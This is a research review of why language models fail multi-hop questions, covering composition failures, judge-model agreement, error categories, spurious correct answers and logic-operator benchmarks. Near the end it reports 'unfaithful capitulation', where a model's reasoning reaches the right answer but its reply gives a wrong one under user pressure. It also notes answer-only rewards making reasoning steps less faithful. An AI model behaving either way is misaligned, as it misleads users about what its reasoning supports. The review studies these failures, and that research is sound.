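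Training left factual stability almost unchanged, so better recall can't explain the improvement, but memorised answers might. The researchers describe no separate test set, and the training sets contain 120, 210 and 300 questions, exactly matching the benchmark's totals at the corresponding depths when odd-numbered depths are excluded. Results at depths absent from training are safer evidence. After training on questions that need two and four facts, the failure rate fell by 19 points at six facts and by 7 at eight.

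A copy of Qwen2.5 trained to imitate written solutions to two- and four-fact questions failed 76.9% of the four-fact questions, compared with 69.8% for the original model. Even if the test questions were in the models' training data, imitating the solutions didn't help Qwen2.5.

### The effect of written reasoning

The standard prompt already asks for one to four sentences of reasoning. When the researchers switched on Qwen3's thinking mode, which allowed up to 16,000 tokens, the model corrected 23 of 32 earlier failures. Its failure rate fell from 57% to 29% at four facts and from 92% to 23% at eight. Its factual stability also fell slightly, from 87.7% to 82.3%, so the extra reasoning seems to have helped with combining the facts rather than recalling them.

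With thinking enabled, Qwen3 failed only 4% of the ranking questions but 53% of those that ask which event came after another. Flawed questions may explain the higher rate. The published example asks which of four events happened after the signing of Magna Carta, and both the Black Death and the invention of the printing press are right. If the reference lists only one, the judge will reject a correct answer half the time. A ranking question has only one right order unless two events share a date.

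The prompt's wording also changes the rate. On the same 122 gate-passing questions, Qwen2.5 answered 26% correctly with the standard prompt, 20% when it had to give only the answer, and 16% with a plain-text prompt. Much of this difference comes from replies that the evidence was insufficient, which count as composition failures. These made up 3% of replies with the standard prompt and 46% with the plain-text prompt.

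### Errors that pass both gates

A wrong main answer can still have causes other than a failure to combine facts. One is an error by the judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which decides whether each answer matches the reference. One of the researchers checked 225 of its verdicts and found only moderate agreement (kappa of 0.44). The judge had accepted 56.5% of the answers that the researcher considered right, and only 23.7% of those from Qwen2.5. The sample deliberately included many doubtful cases, so the judge is probably more accurate overall. If it were no better than in this sample, a measured failure rate of 70% would correspond to a true rate of about 53%.

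The questions and references contain errors too. The paper's breakdown covers 251 failures from two of the additional question sets, not the main 390 questions, and attributes 181 of them to combining the facts. Two of its five published examples are faulty. One question asks what happened after Sputnik 1 but before the moon landing. The model named Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight, which is correct, but the reference is the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the answer is labelled "intermediate variable loss". Another asks for an event between the end of the First World War and the invention of the light bulb, and the reference is the French Revolution, which came before both. Kim, Kang and colleagues would have put such cases under "defective question" in KLEAR. A further 27 of the 181 are abstentions.

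The results also come from models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested larger and newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 967 four-hop questions with four answer options each. When models had answered all four sub-questions correctly, they got about 60% of the full questions right without written reasoning and about 82% with it. When they had missed three of the four, written reasoning did not improve their accuracy.

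The remaining 18% isn't comparable to the double-gate rates because Gu and colleagues used only one gate, and in their multiple-choice format a model can pass that gate or get the final answer right by guessing.

### Failures when all the evidence is supplied

Researchers can put the facts in the prompt so that the result doesn't depend on what the model remembers. *Composition Collapse* does this with invented families, places and numbers, and reports that Qwen2.5 failed 32 of 36 questions after answering all their sub-questions correctly. But the figures are inconsistent. In one group of 33 questions, the model answered 97% correctly, which leaves one error, yet the same row of the table lists 11 failures. The failures in the separate rows also add up to 28, not 32. The test therefore can't support the claim that the problem persists when a model has the evidence.

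*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* provides better evidence. It tested 11 models on chemistry questions with one to four hops, both with and without the exact passages needed to answer them. The passages raised average accuracy from 37% to 69%, and the best models reached 74%. Each passage was only about 188 tokens long, so the models didn't have to search through long documents.

Some of the models had answered immediately, and many of their errors again disappeared when they reasoned in writing first. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to reason step by step over the same passages, its accuracy rose from 56% to 78%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy, without its extended thinking mode, rose from 68% to 81%.

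The remaining errors aren't all failures to combine facts. With the passages supplied, there were 73 questions that all 11 models got wrong, and eight of these had only one hop. In a separate test, where the models searched for evidence in several rounds, at least one model answered each of those eight correctly. The researchers call an error in that test a composition failure if the right answer appeared anywhere in the retrieved text, and 87% of the errors fit this definition. Even when the models had retrieved the evidence for every hop, the rate was 59%. But the researchers didn't check whether a model could answer the sub-questions from the passages, so misreading a single passage can also count as a composition failure.

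In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) had people read the reasoning traces. Two screeners first confirmed that the supplied documents supported a single answer to each of 866 questions. Three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters then gave 2,598 answers, of which 484 were wrong. In 132 of the wrong answers, every step was sound, but the steps were directed at the wrong target or didn't establish the answer given. Most of the others contained a step that neither the documents nor the earlier steps supported, so the model had either misread something or drawn a bad inference.

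### The position of the evidence

A model may also overlook a document it has been given. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) gave five open models 18 documents per question, two of which contained the necessary facts. They placed these two in the first, middle or last third of the prompt. Which third they were in could matter a great deal, but the distance between them within a third made little difference.

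On MuSiQue, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, Ministral-8B scored 29.7% when both of the documents it needed were in the first third and 18.7% when both were in the middle. With one in each, it scored 21.5%, closer to the lower score. The researchers call this the "weakest link effect", since a two-hop answer fails if the model overlooks either document.

To separate overlooking evidence from failing to combine it, the researchers added an instruction naming the two documents that held the answer. On MuSiQue, this raised accuracy by 5 to 11 points when the documents were in the last third. The researchers conclude that the models had mostly failed to notice the evidence. However, the instruction also makes the facts easier to combine by narrowing 18 candidate documents to two, so they treat the gain as an upper limit on the effect of overlooking.

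Llama-3.1-8B makes many errors even without distracting documents. It scored about 23% on MuSiQue with all 18 documents and 40% with only the two it needed. The researchers estimate that looser scoring would raise results by 8 to 15 points, so exact matching accounts for some of the other 60%. The rest must come from misreading, failures to combine the facts, or faults in the questions.

Zhang, Meng and Collier also report that reasoning models largely overcome the position problem. In thinking mode, Qwen3-8B did about as well with 18 documents as with two, and it mostly ignored instructions that pointed to the wrong documents. This result comes from one model, which used about six times as many output tokens on one of the datasets. Naming the right documents still raised its accuracy on MuSiQue by 2.6 to 5.4 points, so it probably missed some evidence.

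Larger models have less trouble finding facts in long texts. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) hid two facts among as many as a million characters of unrelated statements. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of the questions correctly. News questions that needed two to four facts were harder. Given all the relevant articles and 20 others, GPT-5 answered 86% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 82% and Gemini 3 Flash 78%. There were only 50 questions, so these differences could be due to chance.

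A model's size still matters when the model doesn't have to find the facts itself. *DocScope* (2026) tested models on questions about long documents, giving them the relevant pages and the individual facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 92.0% correctly, compared with 78.6% for the much smaller Ministral3-8B.

Longer chains remain difficult even for strong models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered every question that required two linked look-ups but only 67% of those that required five, even with no irrelevant material around the evidence. Adding irrelevant material left its five-step score unchanged but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 57% to 38%. Each five-step score comes from 21 runs, apparently three on each of seven questions, so a single question can change a score by 14 points.

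## Labelling 1,080 reasoning traces by hand and by model

Chu and colleagues had people read reasoning traces to find out why answers were wrong. In August 2025, Yadav and colleagues published labels for traces that led to right answers as well as wrong ones, so their data cover every combination of right or wrong reasoning with a right or wrong answer.

The traces come from six models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, and four smaller models with 7 to 70 billion parameters trained on R1's outputs. All six are well behind today's best models. The six models answered questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki), with 10 or 20 passages supplied for each question. Some of the MuSiQue and 2Wiki questions take four hops.

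Yadav and colleagues drew 240 questions, which gave them 1,440 outputs to label. They then removed examples whose passages didn't contain the answer and kept 1,080. Without this check, they could have counted some of the discarded quarter as model errors. The published percentages, however, fit a set of 1,218 outputs, from 75 HotpotQA questions, 68 from 2Wiki and 60 from MuSiQue.

### Three versions of the categories

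The first version had four labels: effective reasoning, underthinking, overthinking and faulty reasoning. Annotators couldn't agree on when a short trace counted as underthinking. "Lennon sang it, so Yoko Ono" could be labelled effective because it names the bridge and the answer, or underthinking because it never mentions a marriage. Long traces that were also wrong fitted both "overthinking" and "faulty reasoning". The "faulty reasoning" label covered so many kinds of mistake that it gave little information, and without a definition of a hop, annotators found it hard to locate an error in the chain.

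The second version had ten categories, most of which depended on how many hops the model made compared with the reference chain:

- With the same number of hops, a trace could have every hop right and the answer right, every hop right and the answer wrong, or at least one wrong hop.
- With fewer hops, it could have every hop right and the answer wrong, every hop right and the answer right (a shortcut), or at least one wrong hop.
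- With more hops, the irrelevant ones could come after the necessary ones or earlier.
- The other two categories were for traces without any hops and for misread questions.

Annotators still disagreed, mostly about traces that went wrong early. Suppose a model starts by saying that Paul McCartney performed "Imagine" and soon gives up. The false statement could be an irrelevant early hop, part of a short and partly wrong chain, or a sign that the model misread the question. Annotators also had trouble telling a shortcut from flawed logic.

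For the third version, Yadav and colleagues introduced their rule of one hop per new document, so repeated mentions of an entity within a document no longer added to the count. They also reduced the ten categories to seven and added two yes-or-no markers, for overthinking and coverage. Both percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa rose substantially over the three versions. The clearer definitions probably explain much of the increase, but the annotators had also had more practice by then, and they could more easily agree on how many documents a model used than on whether a step was sound.

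None of the seven final categories depends on whether the answer is right. The second version had a separate category for traces with correct hops but a wrong final answer, and the final version groups these traces with the complete successes. A chart of the final categories therefore doesn't show the error when a model correctly reasons its way to Yoko Ono but then answers "Linda McCartney". The annotators recorded separately whether each answer was right, so these errors can still be found by combining the two sets of labels.

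The final version also puts shortcuts that worked in the same category as chains that stopped too soon. If the song's page mentions that its singer was married to Yoko Ono, a model that answers correctly from that page alone has used one hop too few. Its reasoning is classed as incomplete, as is that of a model that stops at "John Lennon".

### The seven categories on one question

The examples below apply the final categories to the Imagine question. They assume that the reference chain uses two documents, the song's page to identify the performer and Lennon's page to identify his wife.

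| Category | Possible trace |
|---|---|
| Right number of hops, all correct | The model finds Lennon on the song's page and Yoko Ono on his |
| Right number of hops, some incorrect | The model finds Lennon on the song's page, then takes the wife from Paul McCartney's page |
| Too few hops, all correct | The model finds Lennon on the song's page and stops |
| Too few hops, some incorrect | The model goes straight to McCartney's page and finds Linda McCartney |
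| Too many hops, trailing irrelevance | The model finds Lennon and Ono, then reads about their son Sean |
| Too many hops, early irrelevance | The model reads about Phil Spector, who co-produced the song, before it finds Lennon and Ono |
| Question misinterpretation | The model sets out to find the year of the song's release |

A trace can be labelled early irrelevance even if the necessary hops are incomplete or wrong, so a model that reads about Spector and then names Spector's wife gets the same label as one that reads about him and goes on to find Ono. Trailing irrelevance, by contrast, applies only if the model has already made all the necessary hops.

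The overthinking marker covers unnecessary reasoning within the right documents. Annotators applied it when a model included details that didn't advance the chain, or checked the same entity or relation more than twice. A trace can have the right number of correct hops and still carry the marker, for example if the model lists all of Lennon's albums before it mentions his wife. The coverage marker records whether the model used every document it needed.

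### Results by dataset and model

| Dataset | Traces with the right number of correct hops | Answer accuracy | Overthinking, average of six models (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2Wiki | Around 80% for most models | Near-perfect | 28% (19–41%) |
| HotpotQA | Fewer, with many extra hops | High | 25% (12–41%) |
| MuSiQue | 45–65% for the larger models | Fairly high for the larger models, poor for the smaller | 49% (37–62%) |

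Extra hops were the most persistent problem across models and datasets. Claude had the highest accuracy on all three datasets and made comparatively few irrelevant hops. The two distilled Qwen models often made extra hops, even the larger one, which has twice as many parameters. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model, distilled from R1, did about as well as R1 and sometimes better.

On MuSiQue, the smallest Llama model's share of fully correct traces fell from 53% on two-hop questions to 16% on three-hop and 9% on four-hop questions. Early irrelevance accounted for 73% of the smaller Qwen model's four-hop traces and 45% of Claude's. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 11 four-hop questions, in which case the counts would be eight traces for Qwen and five for Claude.

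The number of hops alone isn't a good guide to difficulty. 2Wiki's "bridge comparison" questions, such as whether the directors of two films come from the same country, require four documents, yet between 94% and 100% of each model's traces on them were fully correct. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the models can answer these questions by recognising familiar patterns, since the question names both films. Inference questions were much harder, although the paper's example, which asks for the grandchild of Dambar Shah, takes only two documents. The model has to work out that it needs the child of a child. Claude and the larger Llama model had fully correct traces for 50% to 55% of the inference questions. The smaller Qwen model had them for only 10%, and misread another 30% of the questions.

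### Trace quality and right answers

Yadav and colleagues report that right answers came almost only from traces with the right number of correct hops. This is hard to reconcile with their results for R1 on MuSiQue, where accuracy was very high but the share of such traces was much lower. For example, if a model answered 80% of questions correctly but only 50% of its traces were of this kind, at least 30% of its outputs would have a right answer and a different kind of trace.

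Those outputs may contain no mistake. A model that finds Yoko Ono and then reads about Sean Lennon has made every necessary hop, so it didn't reach the right answer by luck. R1 showed this trailing irrelevance in 37% of its traces on inference questions. The share of fully correct traces therefore depends on whether a model avoids unnecessary steps as well as on whether its reasoning is sound.

They also found more wrong answers in traces with early irrelevance than in those with trailing irrelevance, and concluded that early distractions do more harm. The definitions alone could produce this result, because only early irrelevance includes traces that never complete the chain. It would be fairer to count early-irrelevance traces only if the model eventually made all the necessary hops.

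The paper also claims that overthinking on 2Wiki and HotpotQA almost always led to a wrong answer. If so, accuracy on 2Wiki could be little more than 72%, because annotators marked 28% of its traces for overthinking. Yet the paper calls accuracy on that set near-perfect. Perhaps the intended claim is the converse, that most of the few wrong answers involved overthinking. That would be weaker evidence that overthinking causes errors, because hard questions may lead to both overthinking and wrong answers.

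### The two-step judge

Labelling a MuSiQue trace by hand could take about four minutes. Yadav and colleagues therefore gave the annotators' guidelines to a judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, which labelled traces about 20 times faster. The model received the question, the relevant documents and the response. It first listed the hops in the response, then used the list to choose one of the seven categories. The table shows how often its category matched the human label.

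| Model that wrote the traces | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B (distilled) | 73.5% | 65.3% | 53.3% |
| Llama 70B (distilled) | 92.6% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen 7B (distilled) | 75.0% | 66.6% | 46.6% |
| Qwen 14B (distilled) | 88.2% | 65.3% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1% | 76.0% | 62.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% |
| Average | 85% | 70% | 65% |

Agreement averages about 74% over all the traces. The paper's introduction gives a range of 50–75% for the three datasets, but seven of the 18 results are above 75% and one is below 50%, so the range may come from an earlier run. The conclusion's figure of up to 92% is the best of the 18 results, for Llama 70B on 2Wiki.

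According to the introduction, the judge's hops also matched the annotators' in 74% of cases. Most of the categories depend on the number of hops, so a miscount in the first step will usually lead to the wrong category in the second. Many of the disagreements may therefore come from differences in the lists of hops.

The large share of fully correct traces in 2Wiki inflates the agreement rate. If about 80% of the traces are fully correct, a judge that always chose that category would agree with the annotators about 80% of the time, only five points below the real judge's average. If the real judge recognised every fully correct trace, it would have matched the human label on only about a quarter of the flawed ones.

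Correcting for chance also shrinks the difference in agreement between the datasets. If the annotators and the judge both put 80% of Claude's 2Wiki traces and 55% of its MuSiQue traces in the first category, and spread the rest evenly over the other six, they would agree by chance on 65% of the 2Wiki traces and 34% of the MuSiQue traces. Claude's agreement rates of 91.1% and 76.6% would then correspond to kappas of 0.75 and 0.65.

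The judge agreed least with people about the two smallest models' traces on MuSiQue, where errors were most common. This could distort comparisons between models. The judge and people disagreed on about half of Qwen 7B's labels, so its error profile could differ from Claude's partly because the judge misread more of Qwen's traces.

More recent judge models are also worse at classifying errors than at detecting them. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people label 2,044 steps from 437 traces, chosen because three judge models disagreed about them. The annotators reached a kappa of 0.82 on whether a step was flawed and 0.75 on the type of flaw. On the MuSiQue traces, GPT-5.4 scored 80.5 out of 100 for detecting flawed steps but only 53.5 for sorting them into four types. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.1 for detection and 69.6 for classification.

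Yadav and colleagues credit the two-step procedure with more accurate and consistent labels, but dividing a judge's work doesn't always have that effect. When Pham and colleagues had Gemma 4 31B judge one step at a time instead of the whole trace, its detection score on multi-hop questions fell from 77.3 to 65.2, while its score for naming the error rose from 58.9 to 70.2.

### Right answers from wrong steps

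Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2024) measured this problem in an earlier model, GPT-4, in *Analysis of LLM's "Spurious" Correct Answers*. They asked it to answer questions from memory and to list the facts behind each answer as triples, which they checked by hand. At least one triple was false for 31% of the correct answers on 2Wiki, 14% on HotpotQA and 25% on a Japanese dataset.

More than nine in ten of these spurious answers on 2Wiki and the Japanese set came from questions that compare two things. For example, when asked whether Ivan Foster or Ian Paisley was born first, GPT-4 gave Foster's birth year as 1934 instead of 1943. Paisley was born in 1926, so the error didn't change the answer. On 30 questions from 2Wiki that compare numbers or dates, GPT-4 had false triples for 18 and still answered 14 of those correctly, compared with about nine expected from guessing between two options.

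The model's dates were apparently often close enough to preserve the order, so it is debatable whether answers like the one about Paisley were right for the wrong reason. The model had the wrong year for Foster, but it compared the two dates correctly, and the question required only a rough idea of Foster's age. In another example, GPT-4 had to say where Ernest Gottlieb's father was born. It named the father as Leopold instead of Augustus but gave the right town, Dessau. Because the bridge entity was wrong, the correct answer is much harder to credit to the reasoning.

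Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CofCA*, tested models on Wikipedia passages rewritten with invented facts, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. Each two-hop question came with its two sub-questions. GPT-4 answered 44.3% of the full questions correctly, but for 18% of those (8.0% of all questions) it got at least one sub-question wrong. That share was 16% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and 57% for the older GPT-3.5.

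Strict scoring probably inflates these shares. Wu and colleagues scored the sub-answers by exact match, which they note would reject "Messi" where the reference is "Lionel Messi". In a chain with a bridge, the last sub-question has the same answer as the full question, so a model marked right on the full question and wrong on the last sub-question may only have worded the same answer differently.

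Newer measurements give higher figures, partly because they define a flaw differently. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, found flawed reasoning behind 67.9% of the correct HotpotQA answers from three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Judge models gave each step 0, 0.5 or 1, and a trace counted as flawed if its average was below 0.8. A two-step trace with one slightly faulty step averages 0.75 and counts as flawed, while a five-step trace with one completely false step averages exactly 0.8 and passes. The 67.9% figure therefore depends partly on how many steps the models wrote.

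Pham and colleagues report that 51.6% of the multi-hop traces with at least one flawed step still ended in the right answer. This is a share of flawed traces, whereas the other percentages are shares of right answers. If 10 of 100 traces are flawed, and 5 of those and all 90 others end in the right answer, then half of the flawed traces end in the right answer, but only 5 of the 95 right answers come from flawed traces. The next table gives both percentages where the published counts allow it.

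| Test | Right answers with flawed steps | Flawed traces with a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ishii and colleagues, GPT-4 on 2Wiki | 31% | 30% |
| Ishii and colleagues, GPT-4 on HotpotQA | 14% | 16% |
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-4 on invented facts | 18% | 16% |
| Wu and colleagues, o1-preview on invented facts | 16% | 20% |
| Advani, small models on HotpotQA | 68% | – |
| Pham and colleagues, ten models on MuSiQue and 2Wiki | – | 52% |

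Pham and colleagues deliberately selected difficult traces, so the 52% isn't an estimate for ordinary ones. They also call a step flawed if the supplied documents don't support it, even if it is true. A model that adds from memory that Lennon married Ono in 1969 has made a flawed step if no document mentions the date. Ishii and colleagues would have accepted a true fact from memory. Unsupported claims, which include both additions like this and inventions, make up 46.2% of the flawed steps in the multi-hop traces.

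False intermediate facts lower the chance of a right answer. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, models answered correctly in 41.4% of traces without a false fact and 26.4% of traces with one. Some of the gap arises because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared traces for the same question.

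Training that rewards only the final answer can increase accuracy while making the reasoning steps less reliable. When Pham and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters this way, its score on multi-hop questions rose from 17.7 to 39.1, but the share of its steps that a judge model found faithful to the documents fell from 67.7% to 63.6%. Adding a reward for faithful steps raised that share to 74.6% and improved the answers slightly more. A model with eight billion parameters showed the same pattern, with smaller changes. In a model with four billion, rewarding only the answer did not make the steps less faithful.

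### Checked answers for every step

Each question in Gu and colleagues' *Omanic* comes with checked answers to its four sub-questions, so researchers can compare a model's single steps with its final answer. In one question, the model has to identify the author of *Candida* (Bernard Shaw) and his country (Ireland), work out how many three-person committees can be formed from seven candidates (35), and name the Irish party founded that many years before 1968. The answer is Fine Gael, founded in 1933. A model that miscounts the committees as 34 would look for a party founded in 1934, but would probably still choose Fine Gael because the other three options are older.

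The last step was the hardest for every model that Gu and colleagues tested. When GPT-5.4 reasoned in writing, its accuracy on the four successive sub-questions was 94%, 96%, 93% and 80%. Errors carried over from earlier steps explain little of the drop. Without written reasoning, the models' average error rate on the last step was 33.0% when they had to use their own earlier answers and 28.3% when they were given the correct ones.

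Gu and colleagues see this as a bottleneck in combining facts. However, some final sub-questions contain more than one step. In the example, the model has to subtract 35 from 1968 and then recall which party dates from 1933, but the dataset counts both steps together as the fourth hop.

The step scores also give a rough estimate of how many right answers were lucky. If GPT-5.4's errors on the four steps were independent, it would get all four right on 66% of the questions (0.94 × 0.96 × 0.93 × 0.80, with the scores rounded here). Guessing among the four options on the remaining questions would add about 8 points, for a total of 75%, compared with its actual score of 71%. On these assumptions, roughly one in nine of its right answers would be luck, though the true share could be higher because a small slip in one step may still lead to the right option.

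Scores fell sharply when models had to write the answer instead of choosing an option. Unusually, written reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's multiple-choice accuracy from 55% to 73% but lowered its exact-match score on open questions from 21% to 15%. Its responses averaged 1,812 tokens, four times as many as GPT-5.4's. Gu and colleagues read them and found that the final answer was often buried in prose where the scoring program couldn't extract it, so a response with the right steps and the right answer could still be marked wrong.

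## Correct steps followed by a wrong answer

Gu and colleagues' scoring program rejected some responses that contained both the right steps and the right answer. Responses with the right steps that really do state a wrong answer are harder to explain. On factual questions, it is also hard to prove that the steps were right, because readers disagree about what counts as a hop and about some of the facts. The Novel Operator Test, a 2026 benchmark, avoids these disputes by testing logic, where a program can check every step. Because its problems require no factual recall, its results don't show how often the error occurs on questions like the Imagine one.

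### Chains of invented operators

A logical operator turns two true-or-false values into one. The benchmark has four familiar operators (AND, OR, XOR and IF-THEN) and four invented ones (BLIF, TARN, QUEX and DREM). A ninth, ZENT, is XOR under a new name. The prompt supplies each operator's truth table, which gives the result for every pair of values. This is the table for BLIF:

| A | B | A BLIF B |
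|---|---|---|
| True | True | False |
| True | False | True |
| False | True | False |
| False | False | False |

Suppose A is True, B is False and C is True, and the question asks for (A BLIF B) BLIF C. This takes two look-ups:

1. True BLIF False is in the second row, so the result is True.
2. True BLIF True is in the first row, so the result is False.

The right answer is "False". The chain has depth 2 because it uses an operator twice. If a model wrote out both look-ups correctly and then answered "True", its error would belong to the category "correct reasoning, wrong answer".

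Five models each worked on up to 8,100 problems, at depths from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, made 31 errors at depth 7. In each case, a program confirmed that all seven steps were right, but Claude answered "False" when the right answer was True. Ten of the errors were on ZENT chains, eight each on IF-THEN and DREM, and five on TARN. A run with a different random seed produced 34 errors in 300 problems, with the same pattern. Claude also made 19 errors on chains that mixed several operators, and 17 of them had correct steps.

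Other errors in the benchmark occurred in responses with hardly any written steps to judge as right or wrong. GPT-4o answered only 36% of the depth-2 TARN problems correctly, and its responses averaged five tokens. In a later test that asked for written steps, its accuracy on such problems was 100%, compared with 33% under the standard prompt.

### Why every error was "False"

If Claude's errors were equally likely to be "True" or "False", the chance of all 31 being the same would be about one in a billion. Claude evidently leaned towards "False" on these problems. This bias causes no errors on questions where "False" is correct, so accuracy on those questions can't reveal it.

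The benchmark's designers use BLIF and XOR as controls, and Claude made no depth-7 errors with either. But a BLIF chain worked from left to right is True only if the first value is True and all the later ones are False. With eight values drawn at random, that happens in one chain out of 256 on average, so a model that always answered "False" would score almost 100%.

XOR is a better control because about half of its chains are True. It also has the same truth table as ZENT, which makes the two useful to compare. The designers report no significant effect of the name (p of at least 0.49), but Claude's errors at depth 7 don't fit that conclusion. If there were 50 problems for each operator, a split of ten errors to none would occur by chance about one time in a thousand. But an unfamiliar name can't be the whole explanation, because IF-THEN is familiar and still produced eight errors.

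### Before or after the steps

If Claude wrote "False" before the steps, it guessed, then worked the problem out and didn't go back to correct the guess. If the steps came first, Claude wrote that the result was True and then answered "False".

The designers favour the second kind of explanation. They attribute the errors to a failure to read the answer off a long chain, and suggest that seven steps is the shortest length at which Claude can't do this reliably. The errors disappear at eight steps, and the designers suggest that this is because Claude becomes more careful with longer chains.

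The standard prompt tells the model to answer with only "True" or "False". Claude's wrong responses averaged about 348 tokens, so it didn't follow this instruction strictly, but it could plausibly have answered first and then added its working. A guess made before the steps would explain both why the answers lean towards one of the two words and why they have no connection to the steps.

The results of two further tests are consistent with the original answer coming either before or after the steps. When models reread the 31 traces, they reached the right answer every time, which they could do in either case. The errors also persisted when the designers varied the randomness of the output.

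The errors stopped when a new prompt had Claude look up each step in the truth table, fill in the result, and then complete a line headed "Final answer". They fell from 34 in 300 to none, which suggests a true error rate below about 1%. The new prompt both organises the look-ups and puts the answer last. Claude's look-ups were already correct, so better look-ups are unlikely to explain the improvement. Either Claude had previously given its answer before the steps, or the labelled line directly after the last result made that result easier to copy.

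A prompt that only asked for the steps before the answer would help distinguish between these explanations. The designers tried one on 480 problems, but with GPT-4o at depths 2 and 5. For Claude's errors, the most direct check is to record where the stated answer appears in each response.

### Clean paths on factual questions

For factual questions, a program can compare the written steps with a database. In *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024) did this with Freebase, a public database of about 126 million triples. They tested models with between 7 and 175 billion parameters, all now long out of date, on 3,234 questions with two or more hops. Their program turned each written step into the triple that resembled it most, then checked three things in order:

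1. Does every step match a triple closely enough?
2. Does each step start from the conclusion of the one before?
3. Is the final answer right?

An output counts as an answer error only if it passes the first two checks and fails the third. This category is close to correct reasoning with a wrong answer, but it also includes other errors. Suppose a model writes that John Lennon performed Imagine and that his mother was Julia Lennon, and then answers "Julia Lennon". Both statements are true and the second starts where the first ended, so the output passes the first two checks. But the model has followed a relation the question didn't ask for, and its wrong answer follows from its steps. Nguyen, Luo and colleagues also measured how many changes would turn each path into the reference path. If the two paths are identical and the answer is still wrong, the steps probably led to the right answer.

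A false step can also pass the first check. The program averages three numbers between 0 and 1: the similarity in meaning between the step and the triple, and how well the triple's two entities match names in the step. The average has to reach 0.7. Take the false step "Paul McCartney was married to Yoko Ono", and suppose the nearest triple is (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). If the similarity is 0.8, Ono's name matches fully, and Lennon's matches at 0.4, the score is

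(0.8 + 1 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.73

and the program accepts the step. The researchers report that the method did well in a comparison with human experts, so such cases may be uncommon.

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* reports a newer figure, that correct traces led to correct answers for only 28% of the test problems. The researchers trained models on questions paired with either a correct or an incorrect trace, but always with the right final answer, and then checked every sub-step of the traces the models wrote. If the 28% is a share of the correct traces, 72% of them ended in a wrong answer. If it is a share of all the problems, the failure rate could be much lower. For example, if 40% of the traces were correct, 30% of those ended in a wrong answer. The training may also have weakened the link between traces and answers, since training on incorrect traces followed by right answers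 does little to make a model's answers depend on its traces. The figure is therefore a poor guide to models trained in the usual way.

A model can also reason its way to the correct answer but give a wrong one after a user objects. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) calls this "unfaithful capitulation". For example, if a user keeps insisting that Lennon married Linda McCartney, the model's reasoning may still arrive at Yoko Ono while its reply names Linda McCartney. The main evidence comes from five sizes of Qwen3 models, which researchers tested under eight fixed kinds of pressure with the thinking mode on and off. Comparing the two modes links the error to having a separate channel for reasoning. Two other models rarely changed their answers, leaving samples of only 9 to 21 cases. A judge model decided what each trace had concluded, which is weaker evidence than a program's check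 of a truth table. Researchers who classify errors from conversations need to keep the earlier turns, because the final question and trace wouldn't show why the answer changed.

### A wrong closing line

Many traces end with a line such as "The answer is 24". In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) kept the correct steps above that line, put a wrong number in the line itself, and asked models for the answer. Most of the test items were school arithmetic problems with worked solutions.

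| Model | Followed the wrong line |
|---|---|
| Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters | 63–100% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | About 1% |

The arithmetic set had 500 problems, and another 150 commonsense questions, answered in words, tested the same conflict. A factual version would read "John Lennon performed Imagine. His wife was Yoko Ono. The answer is Linda McCartney." Judging by these results, a small model would often reply "Linda McCartney".

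The closing line also distorts a common test of whether models use their written steps, in which researchers put errors into part of a solution and measure how far accuracy falls. When Garcia corrupted the last third of the solutions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B fell by 76 points. When Garcia first removed the closing line from the original solutions, the same kind of corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. The large drop therefore came mostly from the stated answer rather than the calculations in the last third.

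The results suggest that if a small model writes a wrong closing line, its final answer will probably repeat it. They don't show that models often write such lines, because Garcia supplied the solutions that the models read in these experiments. Repeating the line is not necessarily a failure of reasoning, since a model may interpret the task as copying the stated result. Garcia leaves open whether the behaviour is a general tendency or a product of instruction training.

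The effect almost disappears at 32 billion parameters, so it probably explains few errors by the leading models of late 2026. It could still affect error labels if the judge is a small model. Such a judge might copy "Linda McCartney" from the closing line when asked what the steps conclude, find that it matches the stated answer, and miss the contradiction. Deleting the closing line before the judge reads the steps would prevent this.

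### Four causes under one label

An error table may have a row for correct reasoning with a wrong answer, but four different faults can put a response in that row. Evaluators can distinguish most of these faults by comparing, for each response, the conclusion of its steps, the model's stated answer, the answer the scoring program records, and the reference answer.

| Fault | Steps conclude | Model states | Program records | Reference |
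|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip in stating the answer | Yoko Ono | Linda McCartney | Linda McCartney | Yoko Ono |
| Extraction or format fault | Yoko Ono | Yoko Ono, not Linda McCartney | Linda McCartney | Yoko Ono |
| Faulty step that the judge missed | Linda McCartney | Linda McCartney | Linda McCartney | Yoko Ono |
| Wrong reference answer | Yoko Ono | Yoko Ono | Yoko Ono | Linda McCartney |

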